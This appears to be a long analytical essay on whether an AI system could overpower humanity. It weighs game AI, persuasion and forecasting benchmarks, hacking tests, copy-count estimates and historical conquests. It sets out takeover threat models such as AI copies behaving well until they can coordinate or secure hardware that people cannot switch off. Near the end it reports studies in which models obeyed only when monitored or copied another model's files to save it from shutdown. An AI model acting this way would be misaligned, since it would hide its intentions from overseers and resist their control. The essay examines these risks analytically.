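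How quickly a superintelligence could develop new technology depends crucially on how many experiments it could skip, which probably varies a lot between fields. Published data may already support discoveries that nobody has made. But a superintelligence couldn't deduce uncollected data from existing data without a good enough theory connecting them. The need for experiments is therefore a strong reason to doubt that it would have revolutionary technology within days. That need would be less of an obstacle for an AI system that could take its time or didn't need new science at all.

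### Can AI systems win when information is hidden?

Understanding AI also objects that chess players can see everything, unlike the sides in a real conflict. Hidden information used to be difficult for game-playing programs, but they now handle it much better.

| Game | What players can't see | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-player poker | Opponents' cards | Pluribus, 2019 | Beat professionals over 10,000 hands |
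| StarCraft II | Enemy forces out of view | AlphaStar, 2019 | Ranked above 99.8% of rated players |
| Diplomacy | Other players' plans and private talks | Cicero, 2022 | Outplayed people on strategy |
| Stratego | Identity of enemy pieces | Ataraxos, 2025 | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against a four-time world champion |
| Generals.io | Enemy forces out of view | A program from Charles University, 2026 | Beat the two strongest players 189–67 and 32–18 |

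Hidden information makes it harder to judge a move. In poker, whether a bluff works depends on how often the player bluffs with other hands. Opponents will fold if a player bets only with strong cards, and call if the player bluffs all the time. A good player therefore has to choose a whole pattern of play, with some randomness, so that opponents can't work out the cards from the bets.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's poker program, Pluribus, learned its strategy by playing against copies of itself. During a hand, it usually looked only a few moves ahead and considered several ways its opponents might play from there. Its success supports the view that good strategy under uncertainty doesn't require predicting a long chain of moves.

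Poker has relatively little hidden information, since an opponent in Texas hold'em can have only 1,326 different pairs of cards. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the methods that worked best in poker need too much computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows. The paper's program, Ataraxos, has one neural network that proposes moves and predicts results, and another that guesses the hidden pieces. Before each move, it generates likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options against them, and shifts toward the moves that do best.

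Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Dutch championships than anyone else. Sokota and colleagues told him that the program wouldn't adapt to his play, and he had time between games to look for weaknesses, but he won only once. The program also won 38 of 40 games against people at the 2025 world championship, and it cost only a few thousand dollars to train. It may still have weaknesses that Niemeijer didn't find in his 20 games, because the attack on KataGo took an enormous number of games to find.

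AlphaStar, from Google DeepMind, first learned StarCraft from human games, then played against a league of other versions of itself, some of which existed mainly to expose weaknesses in the rest. It ranked near the top of the human players, but that doesn't show that it could consistently beat the best professionals. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that surpassed the best people at a simpler real-time strategy game. After training for seven days on four graphics processors, the program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial.

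Even so, the two strongest people at Generals.io won 26% and 36% of their games against the AI, far more than Carlsen could expect against Stockfish, partly because hidden information adds luck. An agent with a 64% chance of winning each independent round will win a majority of 11 rounds 83% of the time, and a majority of 51 rounds 98% of the time. People would therefore have a much better chance in a conflict decided by one event than in one with many separate contests, where luck would tend to average out and leave the better planner ahead. This is one reason to say that even a clearly superior agent "would probably win" rather than "would certainly win".

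### Negotiation and the missing simulator

The game Diplomacy adds negotiation. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, talk in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies to get far, but their promises aren't binding. Meta's Cicero plays the game using a language model to write messages and a planner to predict the other players' moves and choose its own.

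For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, which took more than 200 player-hours. They translated the messages into a formal representation of their meaning so that they could assess Cicero's communication separately from its moves. Cicero consistently outplayed people because of its strategy, but it had difficulty with deception and persuasion. This fits the critics' view that skill at planning doesn't automatically bring skill at gaining trust. It also shows that an AI system may not need to be especially persuasive to win a game that involves negotiation.

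Diplomacy is still zero-sum despite its alliances, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes. When both sides can gain, it can be hard even to define better play. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) illustrates this with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop and collect their payoffs or to continue and let the total grow. On the last turn, stopping earns more than continuing. The other player should expect this and stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to stopping on the first turn. In experiments with long versions of the game, most people continue and earn more than they would by stopping immediately. A program that assumed perfectly rational opponents would do worse than ordinary people, much as Stockfish plays badly when it starts with a material handicap because it assumes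 perfect replies.

A superintelligence could presumably learn how people really play the centipede game. But every program in the table except Cicero learned mainly by playing huge numbers of simulated games, and even Cicero's game had fixed rules and a clear way to score the result. Ataraxos's simulator performs millions of updates per second, and the one for Generals.io produces more than 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor. Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

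That condition is now a better objection to the comparison with games than hidden information is. A simulator for a conflict between people and an AI system would have to produce a realistic range of responses, including ones people have never needed to try. It wouldn't have to predict exactly what would happen, which chaos may make impossible. But if it left out an important response, an agent trained in it could become very good at a plan that fails the first time someone responds that way.

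## How well do AI systems now plan and compete against people outside games?

Researchers can't stage a conflict between people and an AI system, but they can measure some of the abilities it would require, such as persuasion, forecasting and hacking. The results for persuasion and forecasting can also be compared with a prediction from April 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor said they expected trained people to remain competitive with AI systems in both areas.

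"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. It expects this to hold particularly when the people work in teams, and especially if they have simple automated tools. It argues that trained people are already close to the best possible performance because much of the error in these tasks comes from chance. It also argues that speed, which is decisive in chess, is irrelevant in most areas.

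The predictions have no end date and no threshold for "meaningfully". They also come with the caveat that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI models and people tried to persuade a total of 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The AI persuaders shifted opinion by about 13 points compared with a control group that chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

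| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals themselves, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

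Forty-three people who had lost to the AI returned for eight hours of coaching. They could chat with it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterward they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They had improved by 1 point, which could have been chance.

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Groups of persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many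 of the claims were false.

These results suggest that trained people are near the limit of persuasion at human writing speed, but that writing faster makes a large difference. Speed also mattered in chess, where grandmasters did much worse against Leela in fast games.

The effects mostly wore off. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. An AI system that needed lasting support would probably have to keep talking to people.

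In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

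None of this meets the terms of the prediction about persuasion. People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy. Giving away part of a bonus loses them money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier experiment in which people gave up £20, because people often donate to charity voluntarily.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that both predictions are already failing. It cites suicides linked to conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot may have encouraged him. These cases involve serious harm to the person persuaded, but they include no comparison with a trained human persuader, and it is hard to know what each person would have done without the chatbot. Researchers can't ethically run the experiment that would settle this, so the prediction about persuasion may stay untested for a long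 time.

The experiments also leave out much of what would matter in a conflict. The participants were volunteers talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders people already know and trust. In research so far, labeling messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive, but a label is a much weaker warning than news that an AI system is trying to take power.

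### Forecasting

On September 5, 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal online forecasting contest. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centers and how much Brent crude oil would cost. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winning system's developer spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

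This doesn't quite meet the terms of the prediction about forecasting, though it looks like a refutation. The people who enter the tournaments aren't necessarily the best human forecasters, they compete individually, and many of the questions aren't geopolitical. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

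Metaculus also runs a stricter test, in which a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answer the same questions about future events. The first four results below come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus' research, and the last two from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals | Could the gap easily be chance? |
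|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | No |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | Possibly |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | No |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | No |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Yes |

In the summer of 2026, each team had ten members. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so only the best AI systems are close to the professionals.

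In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made a similar claim about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used statistics to extend the comparison to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same problem among its own caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall.

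Parity on this benchmark may also mean less than it seems, because some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, and that none reliably did better. The superforecasters and the leading AI system were both close to the price, as anyone who simply copied it would have been.

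The prediction mentions elections, but there is little evidence about them. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares human forecasts for 16 races with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, the day before the vote. It uses the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is usually the squared gap between the forecast and the result. Lower scores are better: giving 80% to something that happens scores 0.04, and giving it 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, with one race still undecided. No AI system took part, and 16 races are too few to show much, but the result hints that it is possible to forecast better than a market price.

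The prediction about forecasting has narrowly held, because the best AI systems have caught up with trained teams but haven't meaningfully outperformed them. Both sides should expect parity at this point, though, so it doesn't settle whether people are near the limit. If they are, AI systems will stop improving at about the human level rather than soon pulling ahead. The next few seasons should help show which is happening, although human forecasters are improving too. In one experiment with 991 people, an AI assistant made them 24% to 28% more accurate.

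AI systems' profits on prediction markets suggest that they may come to outperform people. Hindustan Times reports that one developer of AI forecasters turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the most successful of many traders are usually lucky as well as skilled.

To plan a conflict, an AI system would also have to predict how its own actions would change what happens, for example whether a government would shut down a data center if the system copied itself there. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but still trail the best superforecasters.

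Developers cannot rerun real events, but they can partly work around this by testing AI systems on past ones. They show a system only what was known before an event, score its forecast, change its instructions and try again. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests. Even a perfect test of this kind would not show what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

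The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and one forecaster at an AI company believes human judgment still has an edge when forecasting years ahead. But a superforecaster team can take a week and charge more than $10,000 for a forecast that an AI company offers in ten minutes for a few dollars. A planner with thousands of options to compare might gain more from that speed and low price than from slightly better accuracy.

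### Attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

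This is strong evidence that AI systems can carry out a long technical plan without help, at least sometimes. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company could notice the intrusion and cut off access partway through, and it could use its own AI systems to do so.

Outside the laboratory, a group used ChatGPT in October 2026 to produce a complete attack on Google's Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 bounty for it, according to *AI #190*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter. People directed the work, so this shows what a human team can do with an AI system rather than what the system can do alone. Two months later, *AI #197* reported that the US government and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption after advances in codebreaking, though thezvi was still waiting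 for clearer details.

### Longer tasks

METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, also measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

This horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In 2026 METR put it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all of them, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. When METR corrected its statistical model in March 2026, recent estimates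 fell by up to 20%.

Half the time isn't good enough for many purposes, and horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, gave it a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%. Suppose a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* would then be

success = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

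where *T* is its 50% horizon. With *T* at 289 minutes, success would fall to 80% at about 93 minutes. The measured figure is less than a third of that, which suggests that models fail some short tasks for reasons other than length. In a conflict, an agent might not be able to choose only the tasks it was good at.

METR's tasks also have results that someone can score. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested work that is harder to judge. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar result. Two papers are a very small sample, though the original researchers were unusually well placed to judge whether the agents had answered their questions.

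AI companies report that their systems now do some of their research, with human help or supervision. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The same month, Anthropic published an estimate, made using its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

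### Running a business

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs tested whether language models could run a simulated vending machine business over many months. Each model started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. But even the best models sometimes failed, for instance by misreading a delivery date and never getting the business going again. Running out of memory didn't seem to explain these failures.

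Andon Labs later built a version that lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000. This was a large improvement, but the company estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into discounts, and it passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit, although people could still talk them into bad deals.

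Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results probably understate what current systems can do. The results still show why a simulation can mislead. The office staff repeatedly tricked the AI shopkeeper even though they had little to gain, and people would try much harder against an AI system that threatened them.

### Simulated international crises

Some researchers have had language models play governments in a crisis. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models control eight fictional countries and found that all five models tested tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models tried to deceive each other and to work out what the other side believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in.

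These simulations show that models can reason about an opponent's intentions over many turns. They don't show that models do this well, because the models played each other instead of experienced diplomats or officers, and the researchers' rules decided what each move achieved. The results are better evidence of how models might behave than of who would win.

### Why the scores don't add up to a campaign

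AI systems have clearly passed human experts in only one of the abilities covered here, persuading strangers by text. They match the best human teams at short-range forecasting. They can complete some attacks on undefended networks and some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, but not reliably. They are still weaker at judging what makes good research, and were weaker at running a business when researchers last tested them against real people. Nobody has properly measured them against experts in a crisis.

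No single system holds all of these records. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the donations, Claude Mythos Preview completed the network attack, and a program that one person built in his spare time won the Metaculus Cup. A general system might soon match all three, but it would also have to decide when to use each ability, and none of the tests measures that. In each test the researchers chose the goal, and in most, nobody tried to stop the system.

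The tests are also short compared with a year-long conflict. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long as a 16-hour task, or about seven doublings. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that horizons recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a system would reach a one-year horizon a little over two years after METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, around the middle of 2028. It would still fail half the time on software tasks of that length, which involve no opponent.

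Scores for separate abilities could also understate what a system can do, because one ability can strengthen another. An agent that forecasts well can choose whom to persuade, and one that gains access to private messages can learn what would persuade them. The attack on Hugging Face combined hacking with coordination among hundreds of agents, which no benchmark had tested. But it lasted three days, and the agents didn't need to keep anyone's trust, earn money or recover from a setback months later.

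## Could an AI system overcome the resources people start with?

Even an AI system that could plan and carry out a year-long campaign would own almost nothing at the start. Understanding AI points out that governments and large companies already control the essential resources and won't want to give them up. The table lists what each side might bring to a conflict.

| Resource | Who starts with it | What could make it worth less |
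|---|---|---|
| Territory and armies | People | Rival governments may not act together |
| Factories and electricity | People | People need them too, so cutting them off is costly |
| Chips and data centers | People | Their owners lose money when they stand idle |
| Legal authority | People | It binds only those who obey it or fear the penalty |
| The ability to switch machines off | People | Someone has to know which machines, and be willing |
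| Speed | AI system | Factories, experiments and people still take time |
| Copying | AI system | Every copy needs chips and power |
| Shared knowledge | AI system | Copies share their mistakes as well |
| Patience | AI system | Its developer may replace it while it waits |
| Jobs people have already given it | AI system | People can take them back |

Nearly every resource an AI system might hold depends on something people control. Its copies need chips and electricity, and a company that uses it can stop at any time. But people can also come to depend on AI systems. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that one in five American workers now delegates tasks to AI instead of to other people. This gives AI systems access but not authority. Still, the more work a hospital or power company hands over to an AI system, the more it would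 lose by switching the system off.

### Better abilities or greater numbers?

Bostrom argues that an AI system could overcome people's initial advantage in resources through superior abilities. *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving AI systems, long-term strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system with a large enough lead in these could earn money, gain influence and invent technology that people couldn't match, so it wouldn't need to start with factories or an army.

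Barak and Edelman go through the same list and doubt that these abilities would give an AI system control. Hacking, research and productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, who don't usually run countries. They expect greater intelligence to help little with social manipulation, just as it helps a person little in getting a dog to give up a bone. If AI progress comes mainly from more computing power, a system couldn't improve itself very far by rewriting its own software.

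The doubts about manipulation look weaker now that AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters, at least with strangers and for a short time. The objection about computing power is more serious. If a system needs much more hardware to become superintelligent, it has to get that hardware before it has superintelligent abilities to help it do so. But people might give it the hardware because they want a more capable system.

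Holden Karnofsky's argument in *AI could defeat all of us combined* requires only human-level ability. He imagines a system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many copies its owner could run. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce and about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. Because copies don't sleep, they could run for all 8,760 hours of the year, matching the hours of 1.3 billion people who each work 2,000. Karnofsky treats the 300 million as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

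The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- One copy does as much work per hour as one person.
- Training is far more expensive than running a copy.
- The owner uses all the training hardware to run copies.
- The system arrives around 2036, when very large training runs may be affordable.

Karnofsky's conclusion that the copies could defeat humanity also depends on his assumption that they work together against people. He sets aside the question of why they would.

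### How the estimate looks in 2026

More recent estimates broadly support Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion calculations for each token, a short piece of text. On METR's software tasks, it uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. Together, these ranges imply that keeping up with one person takes between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ is near the top of that range, so he may have overestimated the computing power needed, though only for tasks that GPT-5 can do.

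His training run is far larger than any a company could have carried out by then. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware OpenAI used to run its models did about 10²⁵ calculations a day. At that rate, 10³⁰ calculations would take about 270 years.

The number of copies is proportional to the size of the training run. If developers reached human-level ability with 10²⁷ calculations, the same formula would give about 300,000 copies for a year instead of 300 million. An early breakthrough would therefore start with far fewer copies, unless the developers had a lot of other hardware.

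Epoch AI also estimated the number of digital workers directly. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and compared this with the tokens needed to match a person's working day. This gives 80 million workers if people think at about 380 words a minute, or between 2.4 and 24 million if GPT-5 needs as many tokens as it did on METR's tasks. Combining these approaches gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gave only about 100,000.

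Using 2026 spending gives a larger number. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. In 2025, GPT-5 did an hour of a software engineer's work for $1 to $10. At those prices, $40 billion a year would pay for the work of 2 to 20 million people. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. One year of that decline would raise the total to between 26 and 260 million.

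That is still 5 to 50 times fewer than the 1.3 billion full-time workers in Karnofsky's scenario, even assuming Anthropic spends nothing on training. But Anthropic's computing budget is also growing fourfold each year. If both trends continued, the gap would close within about a year, though only for copies as capable as GPT-5. More capable systems may cost much more to run.

These figures make Karnofsky's numbers believable for the late 2020s or early 2030s, so critics would have a stronger case disputing what that many copies could do. Three hundred million remote workers could write a lot of software, but they couldn't guard a building. They would also need some way to organize themselves. If someone found a weakness in one copy, like KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones, all the copies would have it.

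### Chimpanzees, Cortés and Pizarro

Supporters often argue from history that a small or physically weak side can overcome a much larger one, usually citing humans and chimpanzees. Barak and Edelman, like Carlsmith, credit much of the human lead to accumulated culture. They argue that Newton could do more than Archimedes because he had more of other people's work to build on, and that he need not have been smarter. They estimate that the scientific revolution eventually increased economic output about 10,000-fold, even though people's brains were no larger than those of hunter-gatherers.

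If culture made the difference, the comparison gives less support to Bostrom's argument about individual ability and more to Karnofsky's argument about numbers. AI systems already learn from most of what people have written. Epoch AI notes that millions of digital workers could accumulate knowledge much faster than people if each learned from its own work and shared the results. People may therefore lose their current lead in knowledge passed between generations.

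Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, uses the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés had about 500 men, and by Kokotajlo's count they won seven pitched battles against forces 5 to 50 times larger before they first reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with a few hundred men. Both sides in these conquests were human, so the Spanish can't have won because they had a better kind of brain.

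Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish advantage wouldn't have looked decisive on paper. Both sides fought mostly on foot, and the Spanish had some horses and cannons but nothing like a machine gun. He concludes that people may also underestimate how much somewhat better drones and rockets designed by an AI system would help a small country's army.

Critics object that disease accounts for much of the Spanish success. Smallpox and other new illnesses killed a large share of the population, and an army can fall apart after losing a quarter of its soldiers. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had already won his early battles and gained his main allies before the epidemics began. This is a reasonable answer for the first stage of the conquest, but it doesn't show that the Spanish could have kept their gains without the epidemics.

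Cortés also relied on local allies. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, could have destroyed his force but decided to join it instead. Kokotajlo counts this as skillful diplomacy, which supports his argument. It also means that Cortés's small force wasn't fighting alone. An AI system could look for allies too, and people are at least as divided today as the peoples of Mexico were then.

Luck is harder to rule out. Other expeditions failed, including Juan Ponce de León's attempt to found a colony in Florida. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that one or two expeditions of similar size failed for each one that succeeded. If so, each expedition had a 33% to 50% chance of success, and two independent expeditions would both succeed 11% to 25% of the time. The conquests are therefore decent evidence that a small force could beat an empire, but weak evidence that it usually would.

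Another important difference is that the Aztecs couldn't attack Spain, which kept sending ships, weapons and men, whereas an AI system's machines are on its opponents' territory and run on their electricity.

The British East India Company may be a closer match for AI systems that people already use. It began as a trading firm, then acquired an army and the right to collect taxes, and eventually ruled large parts of India. Local rulers granted it some of its privileges because doing so was useful at the time.

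### Can intelligence rescue a hopeless position?

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that sometimes no winning plan exists, however intelligent the planner is. He imagines a system 100 times smarter than people at every kind of problem they solve. Even a casual player could beat it at chess if it had only its king and pawns. He thinks great players of the computer strategy game StarCraft would probably beat it consistently with a 30-second head start.

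Hoel then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent has to defeat every nation without dying. It is like starting StarCraft with one worker when the opponent's bases already cover the map. He says no agent could win the game consistently, and asks how an agent could conquer the world when it can't predict next week's weather.

One reader replied that Hoel's argument depends heavily on the word "consistently", which leaves open that a superintelligence might win sometimes. The same reader pointed out that a plan that works in any weather doesn't require a weather forecast. Hoel also gives no data for his 30-second estimate, and a similar prediction about engines playing without a queen turned out to be much too optimistic for fast chess.

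His argument depends most on the starting position. It is convincing for a single system that breaks away from its developer and has to find everything it needs while people hunt for it, but Karnofsky starts with hundreds of millions of copies that people are already running throughout the economy. Another of Hoel's readers thought it more likely that humanity would "hand over the keys", letting AI systems make more and more decisions until people could no longer manage without them. People would then be in a hopeless position in a conflict with those systems.

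Even a widely used system would still depend on human supply chains, which is a serious obstacle. Advanced chips come from a small number of factories, which need specialized machines, pure chemicals and trained staff from several countries. A reader of Understanding AI's article asked whether a superintelligence could manage with existing power supplies or would have to spend a decade getting planning permission for more. Hardware also wears out. If a tenth of a system's chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, half would be gone within seven years.

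An AI system that killed everyone would therefore need robots that could already mine, build and repair almost everything it used. Disempowering people would require less automation, because they could keep the power stations and factories running while the AI system made the important decisions. An AI system's dependence on human labor is a much better argument against extinction in the near future than against a loss of control.

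Karnofsky also takes the threat of shutdown seriously, because most servers are in a few places. If people realized what was happening, they could attack those places or shut them down, which would drastically reduce the number of AI copies. He thinks the AI systems would first need hardware that people couldn't switch off, or wouldn't dare to. He expects a large population of them to find a way to get this hardware, but calls his account speculative.

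### Would people notice in time?

Many critics expect people to discover a dangerous system while it is still weak. Understanding AI argues that the first superhuman system will be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, so an early attempt to take power would probably fail, and people would learn from it.

Karnofsky argues that a capable AI system wouldn't start a conflict it expected to lose. He compares AI systems to a population under a government it wants to overthrow. Most AI systems would avoid doomed individual attacks and behave well, becoming more numerous and useful until they could act together. He expects some warning signs, since individual systems would sometimes get caught lying or stealing, but he thinks people could attribute these to bugs and keep using AI.

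This reply makes good behavior hard to interpret. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system is waiting for an opportunity. If a waiting system always behaves exactly like a safe one, our estimate should still be 10% after a thousand clean tests. But if a waiting system would make a revealing mistake about once in every thousand tests, a thousand clean tests should lower our estimate to about 4%, and ten thousand should lower it almost to zero.

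The reply is therefore testable to the extent that waiting systems make mistakes. The large number of copies Karnofsky describes would make secrecy harder. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of giving the plan away, a million copies would have a 37% chance of all staying quiet for a year. For ten million copies, the chance would be less than 1 in 20,000. But identical copies aren't independent, since a flaw might appear in all of them at once or in none.

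Researchers can also test whether AI models behave differently when they think nobody is watching. Potter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, where models could act to save another AI model from being shut down. In one scenario, a model was told to evaluate another and shut it down if it failed. Some models followed the instructions when they expected monitoring and broke them when they didn't. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a system can hide what it would otherwise do, and shows that researchers can detect this in at least some current models.

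A follow-up study, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, suggests that training can change the form this behavior takes without making it much less common. The study followed only one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of misbehavior hardly changed, at about 15% to 18%. But the rate at which the model copied another model's files to safety fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while the rate at which it complied only when monitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. Developers who had measured only the copying would have thought the problem was mostly solved.

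None of these tests can show what a much more capable system would do, and they will become less informative if such a system can recognize them. The most useful evidence may therefore come from models that are capable enough to try to hide something but still bad at it, as some current models seem to be.

### AI systems on the human side

People could use other AI systems to help them against a hostile one. Understanding AI observes that anyone playing against a chess engine can run a copy of the same engine and play the moves it recommends, which should win about half the time. According to the article, what matters is whether the best AI system will be dramatically smarter than people advised by the second-best one.

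Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI systems. Both can use AI to write software, design products and analyze data, so the all-AI firm's only advantage is a better strategist. If extra ability soon stops improving long-term strategy, as they believe, that advantage is small, and the firm with more money and customers should usually win.

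They also think people could use AI systems with only short-term goals to prevent attacks, for example by writing software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. That work would be worth doing even if no AI system ever turned against people, because it would also stop human criminals. They add that engineers may be able to extract useful short-term components from a system that has long-term goals.

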